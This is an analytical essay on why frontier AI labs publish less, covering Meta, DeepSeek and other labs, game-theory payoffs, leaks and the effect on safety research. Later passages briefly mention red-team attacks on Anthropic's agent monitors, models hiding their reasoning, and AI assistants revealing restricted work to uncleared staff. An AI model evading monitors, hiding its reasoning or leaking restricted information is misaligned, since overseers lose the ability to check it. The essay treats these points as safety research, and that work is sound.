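Meta fits the prediction less well. Its Fundamental AI Research lab, or FAIR, had long published openly under Yann LeCun, who co-founded it in 2013. The Information reported that in autumn 2025 Meta added another review before FAIR could publish its work. The company had been pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which could help competitors. Six people familiar with the matter said some members saw the review as a new restriction on their freedom.

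A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. An extra review can discourage or delay papers without blocking any, so the denial doesn't contradict the staff's complaint.

Meta was behind its American rivals when it introduced the review, so it should have had less to hide. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April, and it had spent the summer hiring researchers from other labs.

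Meta had also begun to publish less detail about its models before the review. Its July 2024 paper on Llama 3 was more than 90 pages long and gave rough proportions for the training data. For Llama 4, Meta published a blog post and a model card with some basic figures, but no comparable paper. It may have been short of time, or reluctant to draw more attention to a weak model.

Without evidence of what Meta's executives expected at the time, it is fairer to count Meta as a poor fit for the prediction. It is plausible that they expected to catch up and wanted to protect future discoveries, given how much Meta was paying new staff. But if hoping for a lead counts as having one, the prediction can explain secrecy at any lab, whether it is ahead or behind.

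Meta's research may have changed as well as its rules. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that publishing is most useful at the basic end of a spectrum from basic research to engineering, while applied work depends on details of a company's own systems and may not suit a paper. If Meta moved FAIR's researchers towards products, they would publish less even if no reviewer rejected a paper. The same is true of Google DeepMind, where teams working on Gemini get more resources than those doing research, according to ITdaily. But an embargo or extra review applies to papers that researchers want to publish, so a change in the type of work can't fully explain either company's behaviour.

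LeCun considered quitting as FAIR's chief scientist in September 2025, and in November he told staff he would leave Meta to start a company (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). The review was probably only one of his reasons. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* also mentions Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab, and LeCun's rejection of the language models Meta was concentrating on.

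Meta still published valuable work under the review. Khatri and colleagues' detailed study of reinforcement learning came out in October 2025, within weeks of the reported change. The study may have passed review because it relied heavily on methods other companies had already published. Nobody outside Meta has reported how many papers the review delayed or blocked.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

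While they were trying to catch up, the best-known Chinese labs published more about their methods than their American rivals did. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number of parameters and training tokens, the optimiser settings and the chip hours used. It also explained how DeepSeek trained the model with less precise arithmetic to save computing power. American labs had more chips, so they could have gained a lot from such methods.

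Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained his reasons for publishing to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He argued that secrecy gives only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned together. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, and engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work.

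In the inequality's terms, Liang thought that λG was close to zero and that openness helped with recruiting. He was unusually free to act on these beliefs because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's research and the company was under little pressure to make money. He also gave the interview before DeepSeek was famous, when it had less to lose.

DeepSeek didn't become noticeably more secretive after it succeeded. In January 2025 it released R1 with a paper on its reinforcement learning, and its app became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. A month later it released code for some of the systems it used to train and run its models. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, it described a new attention method and disclosed that the post-training budget was more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. The following month it expanded the R1 paper from 22 pages to 86.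 By then rivals had better reasoning models, so the extra details were worth less, but DeepSeek had explained the main method at launch. In its 2026 report on V4, it still disclosed the model's design and size.

DeepSeek has always been less open about its data. It said that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but not what share came from each source. Leaving this out might protect it from competitors, copyright claims or accusations that it trained on other companies' outputs.

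Other Chinese companies became more open after falling behind. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, argued in 2024 that closed models would keep their lead over open ones. In 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models with a technical report. Moonshot, which had kept its earlier flagship models closed, released Kimi K2 that July and explained the new optimiser it had used. Both cases fit the prediction that a lab that is behind has less to lose by sharing.

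Alibaba's record is more mixed. Its researchers published a small change to the transformer's attention mechanism that made training more stable, then used it in the Qwen3-Next models. The paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and the judges praised Alibaba for sharing such results when other companies had become reluctant to. But Alibaba announced its largest model of that year, Qwen3-Max, in a blog post, without releasing the weights or a comparable technical report. It had kept earlier Max models closed too, which suggests a continuing policy of guarding its best products more closely.

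Zhipu kept publishing detailed reports as it came closer to the frontier. In February 2026, a month after it listed its shares in Hong Kong, it published a long report explaining the design and training of its GLM-5 model, even though it now had outside shareholders and paying customers to consider.

The Chinese labs also compete fiercely with one another, and several have models of similar quality, but they have not become as closed as OpenAI. DeepSeek's success seems to have encouraged others to publish. Close competition therefore does not always lead to secrecy. It can increase the benefits of publishing as well as the drawbacks, because a little-known lab needs to attract developers and prove that its results are real. The benefits may be especially large for Chinese companies seeking foreign users who distrust services run from China.

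Government policy may give these companies another reason to publish. In October 2026, AsiaOne reported that China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but would exempt any that were already public through papers or open-source releases. A company that wanted to use a technique abroad could therefore benefit from publishing it before the rules took effect. If Chinese labs publish more in the coming months, they may be responding to the proposed rules rather than to their competitive position.

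### Could misuse or company size explain the change?

Labs might have become more closed because their models became more dangerous. In February 2019, before it had a commercial product, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing possible misuse, and released it nine months later. But it described the model's design and training data from the start. In 2025, it released gpt-oss's weights, which attackers can use at once, but withheld the training recipe, which matters more to rivals. OpenAI's priorities therefore seem to have shifted towards competition, although its experience with GPT-2 may also have made it less worried about releasing weights.

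Fear of misuse is a weaker explanation at Google. Dean reportedly justified the 2023 rule by saying that OpenAI was reading Google's papers. A six-month embargo suits a commercial secret that soon loses its value better than it suits a dangerous technique, though it could give defenders time to prepare. A paper showing that Gemini performs worse than a rival also poses no misuse risk.

The companies' size explains even less, although large companies have more reviewers and more to lose from bad publicity. Google had already clashed with its own researchers over a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models, but it tightened its rules within three months of ChatGPT's launch, just after it had cut its workforce. Anthropic was still a small start-up in March 2023 when it said it generally didn't publish capabilities research, while Alibaba, which has more than 100,000 employees, published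 a method it used in its own models.

How much a lab has to lose explains these cases better than its rank does. Google became more secretive when ChatGPT threatened its main business, and stayed secretive after falling behind because it still had that business to protect. DeepSeek could remain open as it advanced because it didn't depend on sales. Meta is harder to explain, since it tightened its rules when it had few secrets that rivals were likely to want. Zhipu doesn't fit easily either, because it sells access to its models. DeepSeek would be a stricter test of this explanation if it came to rely on paying customers, especially if Liang still believed that it lost nothing by publishing.

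## Can secrecy pay for each lab and still slow them all?

When Google tightened its publication rules in 2023, its researchers could still read everything Meta, DeepSeek and the universities published. A lab that stops publishing gives up the benefits of its own papers but keeps the benefits of other people's, so its decision can't show what it would lose if every other lab stopped too.

### Why two labs might both withhold

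Suppose labs A and B have each finished one result. Publishing its result leaves a lab 3 units worse off on balance and the other lab 5 units better off.

| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A loses 3, B gets 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 5, B loses 3 | Both get 0 |

If B publishes, A gets 2 by publishing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 3 by publishing and nothing by withholding. A is therefore better off by 3 if it withholds, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had published.

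The dilemma arises because a paper's readers gain more than its publisher loses. In a race for a single prize, each lab loses whatever the other gains, so the publisher would lose 5 rather than 3. The labs would then have no shared interest in openness, even if their customers did.

Adding labs increases the group's loss from secrecy without making secrecy less attractive to each lab. With four labs, a published result helps three others. If publishing still lowers a lab's own payoff by 3, each lab gets 12 when all of them publish (3 × 5 − 3), yet any one of them can gain 3 by withholding. If publishing instead lowers its payoff by 3 for every rival that reads the paper, each lab gets only 6 when all publish (3 × 5 − 3 × 3) and can gain 9 by withholding.

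Labs can have reason to keep publishing if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose A and B each finish a result every year, and each publishes until the other stops, then never publishes again. A lab gets 2 a year while both publish, but if it stops, it gets 5 that year and nothing afterwards. If it values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, continuing to publish is worth 2/(1 − δ), which is at least the 5 it would get by stopping when δ is 0.6 or more.

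But labs can hide that they are holding results back. If B takes two years to notice, A will keep publishing only if δ is at least 0.77. Later years also matter less to a lab that expects one company to win permanently before then. With four labs, the others can punish a secretive one only by hiding their results from everyone, including the labs that kept publishing.

Leaks weaken the case for secrecy. Suppose a lab's net loss of 3 from publishing is a loss of 4 to its rival minus a gain of 1 in recruiting and reputation. A leak causes the same loss to the rival but brings the lab no credit. If half of what a lab withholds leaks, it loses 2 by withholding and 3 by publishing, so both labs still withhold. If more than three-quarters leaks, it loses more than 3 by withholding, so both labs publish.

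| Case | What one lab saves by withholding | What each lab loses if all withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs, one decision | 3 | 2 |
| Four labs, publishing costs 3 in total | 3 | 12 |
| Four labs, publishing costs 3 per rival | 9 | 6 |
| Two labs, half of each secret leaks | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two labs, 80 per cent of each secret leaks | Nothing; publishing is cheaper by 0.2 | 1.2, but neither withholds |

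These payoffs measure profit, not technical progress. When both labs withhold, each gives up 2 in profit but 5 in useful knowledge, or 2.5 if half of that knowledge leaks.

Secrecy slows progress if labs work equally hard either way, because they share less knowledge, but complete openness would give them less reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates this second effect for three labs during a period when AI takes over more and more AI research. The paper assumes, based on an AI Futures Project scenario, that racing labs get through this period in 18 months. In its model, complete openness, which goes well beyond what labs actually publish, would stretch the period to 69 months, partly because each lab would then bear all the danger that its own research added.

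### Do labs still use one another's published work?

Secrecy can slow the field only if labs still have something to learn from outside. There is good evidence that they do, at least for models whose developers describe them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in May 2023, three months after Jeff Dean told staff to put products before papers. The technique lets several attention heads share one set of stored keys and values. Each layer of the gpt-oss models has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, according to OpenAI's model card, so it stores an eighth of the data that separate sets would need. OpenAI also credits outsiders for YaRN, which extends how much text a model can handle, and for FlashAttention, which saves memory and speeds up training.

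The optimiser Muon spread without a formal paper. Keller Jordan released it in 2024 as a technical blog post with open code (listed in the references of *Muon-LoGo*, 2026). An ordinary update often changes a layer's weights mainly in a few directions, whereas Muon makes the update about equally large in all directions. Moonshot used a modified version in Kimi K2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek adopted Muon because its models learned faster and trained more stably.

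DeepSeek had to repair another borrowed idea before using it. A transformer normally carries each layer's input forward and adds the layer's output to it. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which carry several parallel copies forward and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked, so it required every row and column of the mixing table to add up to 1, with no negative entries. Mixing then could not amplify the signal. DeepSeek published the fix, so ByteDance and everyone else can now use it.

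| Method | Who published it | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Google researchers, 2023 | gpt-oss |
| Muon | Keller Jordan, 2024 | Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance researchers, 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, with a fix |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta researchers, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 and V4 |

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens instead of one. DeepSeek found that it worked in V3 and kept it unchanged in V4.

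None of this shows how much the labs depended on the papers. A developer may cite a method it would have discovered anyway, or one it could have replaced with something almost as good. Outsiders also can't draw up a similar table for Claude or for OpenAI's best models. OpenAI has hired Jordan, but that doesn't show that it trains its models with Muon, and it may have built gpt-oss from public parts to avoid revealing its private ones.

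Published algorithms may also matter less than they used to. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) says that the model's post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and follows established practice. All the substantive changes were in how DeepSeek produced data and practice tasks. Labs are especially secretive about data, so a rival can know every algorithm a lab uses and still get a worse model.

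### How else knowledge spreads

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. In the summer of 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer as well as John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who went to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve AI.

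The law does little to stop this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. When xAI sued OpenAI, it pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. According to Konduparty (2026), the judge found no evidence that OpenAI had induced an xAI engineer to reveal secrets, and called questions about a candidate's earlier work a routine part of hiring. A researcher probably won't end up in court for remembering which approaches looked promising, though they may for taking a file of optimiser settings.

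Secrets also spread through conversation. The idea behind a better model may fit into a few sentences, unlike the model's weights, which fill many gigabytes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that anyone who wanted the labs' algorithmic secrets could "just go to any SF party". He was arguing for much tighter security, so he had reason to exaggerate. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), drew on advice from 20 experts, some of whom also said that major ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts were most worried about leaks through people, such as staff who give away too much in casual talk or conference presentations.

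Rivals sometimes discover the same thing independently. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris writes that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, and regularly talks to lab staff. If he is right, DeepMind gave its closest rivals less than their published models suggested, and its openness is even weaker evidence that it was willing to help them.

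Rediscovery isn't reliable, though. OpenAI kept the work behind its o1 reasoning model secret for about ten months, and Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the method. If so, OpenAI underestimated what its secret was worth. Once o1 was on sale, everyone could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published its own method four months later.

Chinese labs use all these channels and others. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that they keep up partly by innovating and partly by training on American models' outputs, and that they may also get secrets through hacking and insiders.

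Nobody has measured what share of secrets leaks, but the gap between labs gives a clue. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning. DeepSeek had fewer chips than the American labs, so secrecy can account for only part of that gap. But the estimate understates how much more the leaders know, because they have unreleased models and copying a model's outputs can narrow the gap without revealing how its developer trained it. It also can't show whether the leaders would be further ahead if they had shared more with one another.

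### What secrecy costs inside a lab

A lab that wants to prevent leaks has to keep secrets from its own staff. While OpenAI was developing o1, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes a person familiar with the rules who told the *Financial Times*, "You either had everything or nothing." It adds that OpenAI has since refined its approach. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the policy frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

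Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The lowest two impose little burden. The third should stop criminal gangs and most dishonest employees, but it requires a lab to divide its research into formal compartments, and staff start to notice the restrictions. The highest might stop the most capable governments, but nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That is a particular problem in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, but those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive.

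Secrecy between teams in one company could plausibly also lead them to run the same experiment without knowing it, though the accounts of OpenAI's rules mention only slower collaboration, not any particular case of repeated work. Such repetition may not cost a rich lab much, since even repeating Meta's whole study of reinforcement learning would cost only about $1.2 million in computing. The lost time could matter more, because the lab might have spent those weeks on a new idea.

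OpenAI accepted slower collaboration to protect o1, so it must have expected leaks to do more harm than the slowdown. This is better evidence of how much it valued the secret than a refusal to publish would be, because the company was restricting its own work.

### Could AI systems replace outside ideas?

A lab whose AI systems can do research may need other people's papers less. If it can ask thousands of AI agents to propose and test improvements, it may rediscover in a week what a rival took months to find.

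For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models able to speed up AI research, half expected labs to keep such models to themselves and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In three interviews, researchers doubted that labs could keep their advantage anyway, because of staff moves, spying and parallel discovery.

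But AI systems could make published work more useful as well. They can read every new paper and try out its method within hours. Computing power also limits how many ideas a lab can test, a constraint that came up in 11 interviews. If AI agents propose 1,000 changes a week and the lab has enough chips to test only 50, a rival's paper showing which of the 1,000 worked would still be valuable.

Automation could make secrets easier to keep, since AI agents don't take jobs at competitors or socialize with people from other labs. If fewer people understand a lab's best methods, fewer can leak them. Shlegeris expects gossip to dry up and releases to slow if one company pulls well ahead. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI assistants with broad access to a company's code might reveal restricted work to staff without clearance.

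Faster research also makes any given delay more damaging. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a rival or outside researcher who is three months behind has missed as much as someone six months behind would have missed before.

### Does secrecy fall more heavily on safety research?

Labs withhold more of their capabilities research than their safety research, but which field loses more also depends on how much of the missing knowledge people can get in other ways. Suppose labs withhold capabilities findings worth 100 to their rivals and safety findings worth 40 to outside researchers. If rivals can replace 80 per cent of what they miss and outsiders only 25 per cent, capabilities research loses 20 and safety research loses 30. If outsiders could replace 60 per cent, safety research would lose only 16.

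| What labs withhold | What a rival lab can use instead | What an outside safety researcher can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and optimiser | Published methods, new hires, its own experiments | Open-weight models, which are often good enough |
| How safety training fits into the full recipe | New hires and its own training runs | Small experiments on open models, which may not carry over |
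| Abilities of unreleased models | Its own unreleased models | System cards, or waiting for the release |
| Failures of monitoring and uses inside the lab | Experience with its own AI agents | Risk reports with parts removed |

This comparison supports the view that safety research suffers more. Shlegeris thinks the most important things insiders know are how labs train current models to behave well, which problems come up and how staff deal with them. He considers algorithms and architecture the least important. For example, outsiders know very little about how labs shape a model's character, or how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes it more capable. Rival labs have to solve these problems for their own models and have the staff and chips to try, but outside researchers have no frontier model to train.

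Outsiders know even less about how labs use their best models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know, including how long the models work without human direction and how much of their work on training new models gets expert review. It also describes how David Rein of METR, given access, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Few people get such access, and testers depend on companies to grant it voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as one person told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

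Yet the same post by Shlegeris contains the best evidence that outsiders don't miss much. He guesses that joining a frontier lab would help his safety work about as much as learning now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months, and the lab staff he asked mostly gave similar answers. He thinks he knows enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions. Some insiders told him confidential information had moderately changed their view of the risks, while others said it had made little difference.

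His estimate probably understates the delay for most outsiders, since few have as many friends inside the labs as he does. A university researcher in another country might be much further behind. The estimate also averages over all kinds of information. A delay of 2.5 months hardly matters for a general method, but it could be too long for a warning about a model that a lab is already using to build its successor.

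A stronger objection is that most safety research doesn't need the labs' secrets. Shlegeris points out that most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on details such as a model's architecture or optimiser settings. Anyone can study open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, and labs publish many of their own safety findings. But a company trying to build a better model needs the recipes and data that labs withhold, so on this view secrecy slows capabilities more than it slows safety research.

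That argument works for general research, such as how transformers store facts or whether a new training method reduces deception, but not for questions about a particular closed model. Nobody can learn from DeepSeek's weights whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch Claude misbehaving, or whether OpenAI's training has taught a model to hide its reasoning. Safety staff inside a lab can investigate these questions for their own models, so secrecy hinders them less. How much safety suffers overall therefore depends on how far the public can rely on each lab to assess itself.

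Charnock and colleagues think labs could give outsiders much of the information they lack without helping competitors. Labs would publish summaries and show the sensitive details to regulators or to auditors who sign non-disclosure agreements. This would help the few people who get access. But an auditor who learns how a lab trains its models couldn't share it with other safety researchers, even though an engineer who leaves for a rival can use much of the same know-how there.
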